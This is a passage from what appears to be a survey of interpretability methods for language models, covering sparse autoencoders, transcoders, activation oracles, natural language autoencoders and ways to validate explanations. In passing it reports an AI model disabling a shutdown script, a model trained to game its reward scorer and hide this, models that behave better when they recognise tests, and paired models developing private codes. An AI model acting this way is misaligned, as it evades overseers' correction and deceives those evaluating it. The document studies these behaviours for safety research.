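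The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as high as the trained one on interpretability, and roughly 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. Together with Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers, this is good evidence that a coherent description doesn't show that an SAE has learned a real feature. The case against reconstruction and editing scores is weaker, because strict freezing clearly lowered both.

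Korznikov and colleagues noticed that explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions were still close to their starting points, and 0.86 by the end. They suggest that SAEs may work largely by making small adjustments to random directions. This could help explain why different seeds lead to different features, and why Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training.

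They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately. The rule is sensible as long as readers give the strictly frozen versions more weight.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Even a perfect SAE describes only what a layer's activations contain, not how the network computed them. Transcoders, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, are meant to fill this gap. Like an SAE, a transcoder has an encoder, a sparse list of features and a decoder, but it learns to predict a network component's output from its input, and so imitates a step of the computation.

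This makes it easier to trace how one feature influences another. Suppose a feature in an early layer writes the direction (1, 0, 2), and the encoder of a later feature reads with weights (0.5, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2.5, so the early feature at strength 2 adds 5 to the later one's score. With SAEs, the same influence has to pass through the original component, whose response depends on everything else in the input.

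*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features are easier to interpret than SAE features. But it compares them using automated descriptions, and SAEs trained on random networks can also score well by that measure.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers drew attribution graphs using transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. Each graph shows which features contributed to a model's answer to one prompt, and through which other features. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas features to Texas features and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, its output was "Sacramento".

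That intervention is better evidence than a convincing label because it tests a predicted step inside the original model. The graph itself is less independent of that model. The researchers add in whatever the transcoders failed to predict and hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed, so that the transcoders reproduce its answer exactly. These two steps guarantee the exact agreement, and the graph does not explain why the model attended to the words it did.

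Transcoders are also trained for much the same mixture of reconstruction and sparsity as SAEs, so their features could likewise depend on the random seed or stay close to their random start. Korznikov and colleagues note that their frozen controls would work on transcoders, but they did not run them and don't claim that the gaps would be the same. A newer competing method needs no learned dictionary. Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Aryaman Arora, one of the creators of AxBench, and others traced circuits through a model's ordinary units. If this works as well, it will be a simple baseline for attribution graphs to beat.

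## Text explanations of activations, 2025 to 2026

The features of a sparse autoencoder need labels before anyone can read them. Since 2024, researchers have tried to skip the labeling by training language models to describe activations directly in English. The two best-known methods, activation oracles (2025) and natural language autoencoders (2026), were announced, tested in control experiments and repaired in under a year, and some of their inventors ran the tests.

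### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and a question in plain English, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four language models. Each oracle started as a copy of the model it was meant to explain.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's own computation, the program adds the activation v to the oracle's activation h at that placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

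h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its length. This scaling lets an oracle take activations from different layers without separate tuning.

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about conversations in which the model had instructions on how to behave, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) just before or after the place the activations came from.

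They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing, so the oracle could not have copied it from there. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles equalled or beat every other method, including clever prompting.

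But the wording of a question can suggest the answer. If someone asks an oracle whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker, "yes" may be only a guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles with a simpler procedure. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and the oracles sometimes made up answers with great confidence. The method the researchers proposed in May 2026 does not use questions.

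### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a small error, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further:

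error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads the reconstructor to (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.08. If another leads it to (1, 0), the error is 0.8, so training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as variance explained, as researchers do for sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.4, an average error of 0.08 gives a variance explained of 0.8.

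This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both halves a "warm start". They showed Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text and asked it to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each piece stops. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The explanations therefore begin as imitations of another model's guesses. The warm start alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbaliser close to its starting style.

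### The inventors' evidence

When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text for the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to Opus's own activation. Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

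The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus for an odd number, while a hidden instruction stated that even numbers earn a reward, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. But the setting is fragile, and they could not reproduce Opus's original behaviour through the public version of the model.

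The researchers also checked several findings by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect and then find training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response untranslated. In another case, Opus reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's texts suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

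The most demanding test was an audit of a model whose hidden motive was already known to the testers. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind these habits. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is good evidence that the NLA's text contained useful information. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have contained information about the flaws from the start. The text from NLAs trained on a later layer also did not mention the motive.

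Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. NLA explanations contained such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. They recommend using the rate only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

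Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is the many false statements in the texts. One text for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of statements about a text's theme were true, compared with 24% of those about details. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training while reconstruction improved, which is a reason to doubt that reconstruction measures truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the texts for themes and checking any hypothesis by another method.

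### Starting from false explanations

The warm start also makes a null control possible. If reconstruction favours true explanations, an NLA that starts with false ones should either reconstruct badly or learn to produce true ones. Later in 2026, an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, tested this using warm-start descriptions in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. The rest of the training stayed the same.

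| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Statements true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Statements true of the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, but more than 99% of its statements were still false. Training made even the normal NLA less truthful.

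Claude had not followed its instructions perfectly, which may explain much of the result. It nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Another NLA, trained only on the paragraph about the last word, scored 0.67, so a few correct words may account for most of the score. The reconstructor may also have learned to decode the false statements, since Claude's inventions still depended on the text it was reading.

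A companion experiment gave a result more favourable to NLAs. It added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every description in the warm start, and training removed the sentence almost at once. The verbaliser has limited space, and a sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information. But a falsehood that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training creates no pressure to remove it. These experiments used one small model and little training data, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

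### Changing one claim at a time

A high score for a whole explanation may hide the fact that most of its details contribute nothing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual details in a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test changes one claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes:

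drop = score with the original claim − score with the changed claim

The score is 0 for a reconstruction that matches the activation no better than a random mismatch, and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose an explanation mentions a festival in Chicago and scores 0.84. If changing "Chicago" to "Boston" lowers the score only to 0.83, the reconstruction hardly depends on the city. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a threshold.

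The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. A true claim can be ungrounded if the reconstructor doesn't need it, so the ungrounded claims weren't necessarily false.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test often misses claims that do reflect the activation. When an activation was known to contain a topic, a related test found the topic only 28% of the time. Careless edits cause the test to count too many claims as grounded. One language model that Dingeto tried for the edits often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded. The published figures use edits from another model, which were valid 99.3% of the time.

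The general topic seems to account for most of the score. Paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding the words that carry their content lowered it to 0.04. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. Many details may therefore be missing from the activations, in which case the verbaliser has to make them up or leave them out.

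Dingeto found that an NLA's explanation can score highly even when much of it is false. The experiment used small language models trained on stories built from a template, so the correct content of every explanation was known. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the NLA's text put Mia in a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94. Changing the false word "mirror" lowered the score by 0.11, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code in which "mirror" carried information unrelated to mirrors.

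To confirm this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the first pair's texts. In the parts of the explanations that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

Dingeto made this swap only in the artificial setting, which leaves open whether NLAs for real language models use such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and found only small losses. Those changes would disrupt a code that relied on spelling or word order, but a code in which "mirror" stood for something else might survive them, because the French word for mirror could carry the same hidden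 meaning. An independent reconstructor is therefore the better test.

As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the model under study with extra probes that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. On Pythia 160M, a very small language model, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser then reported from the text were correct, compared with 6% without the remedy. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires further training.

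### Identifying a state without explaining it

Better reconstruction might reduce the false details, but Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction would still be the wrong test. In their example, the first part of an explanation is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part would not affect the score, and replacing it with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would matter only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

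So a text can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. An intervention can test what the state does, whereas a reconstruction score involves no prediction about it. In the work on attribution graphs, for example, swapping Texas features for California ones tested a prediction about what the Texas features did.

Editing an NLA's text changed Opus's rhymes and its choice of numbers, and Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the output. But they point out that this evidence came from steering the model, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for any wording that led to the same activation. They also think the steering results can be interpreted in several ways. The state that responded to "penalty" might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers. Likewise, a state that differs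 between tests and ordinary use might represent a suspicion of being tested, or just the artificial style of test prompts.

This argument is sound as a criticism of the score, but it is less damaging to the inventors, because they checked their case studies in other ways and never treated reconstruction as proof. The harder problem is that those checks are often unavailable where people most want to use NLAs. If a model conceals a motive, nobody has a record of the true motive to compare with the explanation. Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the part of an explanation that identifies a state from the part that describes its role, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

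### Reading the transcript instead

Even an unreliable explanation may help someone predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders with the simple baseline of reading the conversation. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on NLAs, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

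The researchers first collected odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict such results. It saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. In some runs, Opus could also use one of the three tools up to five times.

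None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the score changed by −0.005 with oracles, −0.012 with NLAs and −0.005 with sparse autoencoders, all within the range of chance. The outcome was the same when the researchers tried different settings, other language models as predictors and a night of automated prompt tuning.

The tools did affect individual answers, but they misled Opus about as often as they helped. An NLA's text usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, a language model found the cause stated explicitly in the NLA's texts only 0.6% of the time.

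This seems to conflict with the successful audits. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive or secret word stands out because it has nothing to do with the conversation, so an auditor can spot it in the text. The cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the conversation, and it is hard to work out which part mattered.

They also questioned whether Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had needed NLAs to make the discoveries in their case studies. They described four of the puzzling behaviours to two older Claude models, trained before the NLA work appeared, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This is a fair baseline, because defenders of NLAs value them as a source of ideas. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the published causes, which may have influenced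 the wording, and an investigator with only a list of guesses wouldn't know which one to pursue.

In the tools' defence, the study let them only read activations, because a predictor that could intervene might simply run the experiment instead of predicting its result. It therefore didn't test steering with NLAs, which had supplied some of the best evidence for them. Nobody would need an NLA for the study's questions, since editing the prompt answers them directly. But Karvonen and colleagues see the failure as a bad sign for harder questions where no such check exists.

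### Repairs, and the cost of longer training

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tried to fix some of these faults. Mossing had also worked on the original NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing studied Qwen3-8B and judged NLAs by how much they helped with audits, not by reconstruction alone.

One group of tests involved guessing facts about a document's author, such as age group, native language or historical period. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed these more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the document itself. Opus 4.8 did much better from the document alone, so a strong reader might gain little from the NLA.

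In another test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If it chose the marked answer but got the question right without the mark, the mark had influenced it. A language model then read the NLA's text and judged whether Qwen had been influenced. Like the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, this one measures whether the text reveals a cause of the answer, and not just what the prompt contained.

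The original NLA's verbaliser reads one layer at one position in the text. The improved one reads 28 layers, because some secret words were easier to recover from early layers. It also receives a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text. During a short last phase of training, Opus 4.8 rewarded true statements and penalised false ones.

The improved NLA beat the original on most of the tests, and the last phase made its statements about the text substantially more accurate. Opus 4.8 also graded that accuracy, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the accuracy reward throughout training instead of only in the last phase, the NLA avoided mistakes by becoming vague. The original NLA had wrongly named two universities when describing an announcement from a Korean language programme. The one trained for accuracy throughout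 referred to an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" at what was likely a university.

Scores for detecting the influence of a hint, however, barely changed, which is consistent with the negative result of Karvonen and colleagues. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

They also tracked the scores over 500 training steps. All the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of the training, but it got worse at identifying a document's historical period and at naming the technique that Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. The verbaliser has limited space, so it may have replaced information that an auditor would want with information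 that helps to rebuild the activation.

An explanation can help the reconstructor by quoting the original text, without explaining anything. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that read activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the original NLA. They then gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the text. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the variant with its explanations.

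## What the field has concluded about validating explanations, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, researchers had refuted many saliency maps and descriptions of single units, and were asking why people had believed them. Leavitt and Morcos blamed an over-reliance on intuition and, above all, hypotheses too vague for any experiment to refute. Others have since proposed judging explanations by statistical tests, shared benchmarks and practical usefulness, but they disagree about which the field needs most.

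### Predictions that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim about units that respond to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such units are "the foundation" of how a network works is the weakest version, because nobody can say what result would refute it. A stronger version predicts that such units exist, but they might exist even if the network didn't need them. A still stronger version predicts that disabling them lowers the network's accuracy.

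The strongest version predicts that disabling a curve unit will hurt accuracy on pictures of round objects, and that disabling a more selective unit will hurt it more. It also includes a rival explanation, in which the network relies on directions for curves that are spread over many units. If that is right, disabling those directions should do more damage than disabling single units.

The choice of experiment also matters, because disabling a unit in a trained network shows only whether that network, which learned with the unit present, now depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units at all by training some with a penalty on units that respond mainly to one category. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

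A specific prediction can come true for the wrong reason. When Makelov and colleagues patched a single direction in GPT-2, the model's answer changed as predicted, apparently because the patch switched on a path the model doesn't normally use. So researchers also need to ask which other explanations would predict the same result.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) tries to answer that question with statistics. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations.

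The analysis had tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in 20 comes out positive by chance, so 1,000 tests on a dead fish will produce about 50 false positives. A standard correction for multiple tests removes them.

That correction solves only part of the problem in interpretability, where the paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

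- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or, as with the salmon, on uncorrected tests.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for instance because the researcher looked for a single direction and the network stores the property in some other way.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
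- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher finds that a probe can read a property from the activations, and reports that the network computes it.

Collecting more data helps with estimation error, but it does little for the other three.

### Why rivals can fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as an estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of how people will vote. Researchers first have to decide which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure the error in a wrong answer. An explanation e then has an average error:

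L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

where D is the error measure. The best explanation has the lowest L, and it is identifiable if no other permitted explanation does as well.

In the paper's very small example, the input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To find which units produce the output, a researcher can test each possible answer by setting the units it omits to zero. Suppose X is 1 half the time. The middle column of the table gives the average error when the researcher asks only for the network's output on ordinary inputs. The right-hand column gives the average error when half the questions are of this kind, a quarter are about the output when A is forced to 1, and a quarter are about the output when B is forced to 1.

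| Explanation | Ordinary questions only | Interventions added |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.125 |
| B alone | 0 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Three explanations are perfect on ordinary questions. Preferring the simplest makes things worse, because it rules out the correct explanation and doesn't distinguish between A and B, which are interchangeable. Interventions settle which explanation is correct. For example, if B is forced to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but "A alone" predicts 0.

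Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so asking fewer questions can't make an explanation identifiable. The right interventions are obvious in this example, but in a large network different backup paths may operate in different contexts, and the paper acknowledges that researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. In such cases it recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of choosing one arbitrarily, but a large model may have too many to find or read.

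Under the framework, researchers also choose which questions to ask. They can still pick ones that favour the explanation they like, although they would have to say so.

### Comparing a network with random ones

The easiest of these recommendations to follow extends the randomisation test from saliency maps to any method that produces a score. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B control networks, for example copies with random weights, and calculates

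p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means the trained network's score would be surprising if the network were no different from the controls. If none of 20 controls scores as high, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares a trained BERT model with 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. A third test used the activations of Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about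 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

Much of what these probes found was therefore already present in the words. The film review result means that doing better than chance is the wrong standard for a probe. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its lead over the random copies grew in the later layers and the test used only 1,000 sentences.

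As with the salmon, researchers who run this test many times have to correct for multiple comparisons. Twenty controls are enough for one comparison, but testing each of BERT's 12 layers requires 12 comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving about 0.0042, and p can't get that low with fewer than 239 controls. Running that many is practical for small probes but not for a method such as a sparse autoencoder, if it has to be retrained for every control. The paper suggests controls that take less compute, such as shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random or randomising a single block of the network. Each tests a different alternative, so researchers have to say which one they used.

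### Why controls are not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) starts with an example from physics. Scientists looking for a simpler description of a complicated system often require that the description's variables predict their own future. A description that turns every state into zero meets this requirement perfectly, because the next value is always zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. The paper proposes also requiring the description to preserve some quantities chosen beforehand, which the all-zero description never did.

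A similar problem affects comparisons between neural networks. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score for how similar two sets of activations are. It can't validate a proposed map from one network's activations to another's, because the score doesn't depend on the map. A randomly rotated map gets the same score. In tests on Pythia models, a rule that accepted a map for either high CKA or accurate reconstruction let through 12 of 20 false maps. An intervention test changed an activation in one model, applied the mapped change to the other, and compared the effects on their outputs. It rejected all 20 false maps and accepted the four genuine ones.

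Null controls exposed the weakness in both cases. In the paper's experiment on sparse autoencoders, however, the usual test passed its controls. The test labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. None of the 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled versions of real features, met this threshold.

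The paper then took the 150 features with the highest scores from each of four autoencoders, removed each feature's contribution from the model's activations, and measured whether this mainly hurt predictions of the labelled token:

S = (increase in loss on the labelled token − increase in loss elsewhere) ÷ standard error of the difference

A label counted as supported if S was above 1.96 and the loss (the model's prediction error) on its token had risen. Excluding features with too few test examples or no suitable comparison left 405. The intervention supported 45% of their labels, versus 0.5% for comparison features that were about as active but had different labels.

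The labels therefore contained information, but more than half failed to predict the effect of removing the feature. Those labels may still be correct, since another part of the network may compensate for the missing feature. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, the results supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers also tried the removal test on directions calculated to affect a chosen token. It detected 90% of these in the smaller Pythia model but often missed them in the larger one, so a negative result in the larger model is hard to interpret. The features tested had the strongest labels, and typical features might do worse.

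### Shared benchmarks

Readers can't easily tell whether a new method is an improvement if every group chooses its own tests. Two benchmarks from 2025 try to fix this. SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, puts sparse autoencoders through the same tests. Better scores on the usual proxies did not reliably mean better results on practical tasks. MIB, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for locating circuits and variables inside language models. In its tests, sparse autoencoder features did no better than a model's ordinary units.

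Benchmarks are most convincing when the right answer is known. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely. The methods produced plausible results that missed how the chip processes information, a failure that would have been hard to detect without a diagram of the chip.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a "model organism", a model that researchers have trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. Examples include the secret-word models used to test activation oracles and the version of Claude Haiku that put chocolate in recipes. Researchers who train a model organism in a realistic way can't be sure what it has learned, but forcing it to learn something specific may produce a model unlike any that comes from ordinary training.

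Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much this matters. They trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods. Some added the quirk to a finished model, and one worked it into part of the model's original training data. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk might be easier to find.

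The results still varied widely with the training method, and the method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed between models. Even regenerating the training data for the submarine quirk changed the scores. Shuffling the data made little difference, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk.

They also made 96 "students" by training clean models on text written by the models with quirks or by models instructed to show those quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. This may be because the training data for most model organisms has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that students don't inherit.

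This casts doubt on some of the good results for activation oracles, but a low score does not always mean the tool failed. The oracles read activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. If a model mentions submarines only in military contexts, its activations may contain no sign of submarines while it answers a question about gardening, and an oracle that finds none would be correct. High scores on the usual model organisms may depend on training that leaves traces even on unrelated prompts. The best results also generally required comparing the model with the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

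Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods and some student models, and report how strongly each model shows its quirk. Their own models had only about a billion weights and no dangerous behaviours, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

### Usefulness as the test

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts with a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops more complicated ones only if these fail.

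Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

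This practical result came from a very incomplete understanding of the model. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to know whether such an intervention shows how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test or just causes side effects. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help distinguish these possibilities.

The team also expresses regret about its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and reduced their reconstruction error, but did not know what a given amount of error meant. It learned more from the disappointing probe results that led it to give the method a lower priority.

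An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness benchmark without a null control can produce false discoveries. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that the pragmatic approach favours any method that outperforms those that ignore a model's internals, whether or not it leads to understanding.

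Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model misbehaves can try to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops it. The team did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished its work. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it, and once the prompt clearly stated that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the team did not need to look at activations to find it, so the example also partly supports the forum post.

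### The case for just looking

Strictly requiring tests might rule out discoveries that nobody knows how to measure yet. Olah and Jermyn's March 2024 essay *Reflections on Qualitative Research* compares interpretability to biology when scientists first saw cells through a microscope, which had to happen before counting cells could be useful.

They are suspicious of papers that define a metric, assume it tracks some property, and then measure it carefully. In an example they give from Anthropic's own work, summary statistics made a new way of training dictionaries look promising until somebody inspected the features.

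They propose the "signal of structure" as a safeguard. An observation is trustworthy if it contains a pattern that is too complex to be noise and could only have come from the object under study. They say the weights connecting curve detectors in an image network meet this standard. Some saliency maps fail it, because their striking patterns come mostly from the photograph.

The second condition matters most, and it is difficult to check by looking. Pictures from guided backpropagation seemed full of structure, and researchers saw how much of it came from the input only when they applied the method to a network with random weights. Sparse autoencoders also find describable features in language models with random weights, because the text itself has structure. A researcher who relies on this signal will therefore often need a null control as well.

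One of AxBench's creators, who began in linguistics, has some sympathy for this view but worries about where it leads. Linguists still call Noam Chomsky's Minimalism a "program" more than 30 years after he proposed it. A field without benchmarks also tends to follow fashion, because prominent groups get attention whatever they do and outsiders have no accepted way to prove that an idea works. The researcher grants that benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas, but points out that AxBench took only a few months and little money to make, so a benchmark that starts to hold the field back can be replaced.

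### Avoiding the problem altogether

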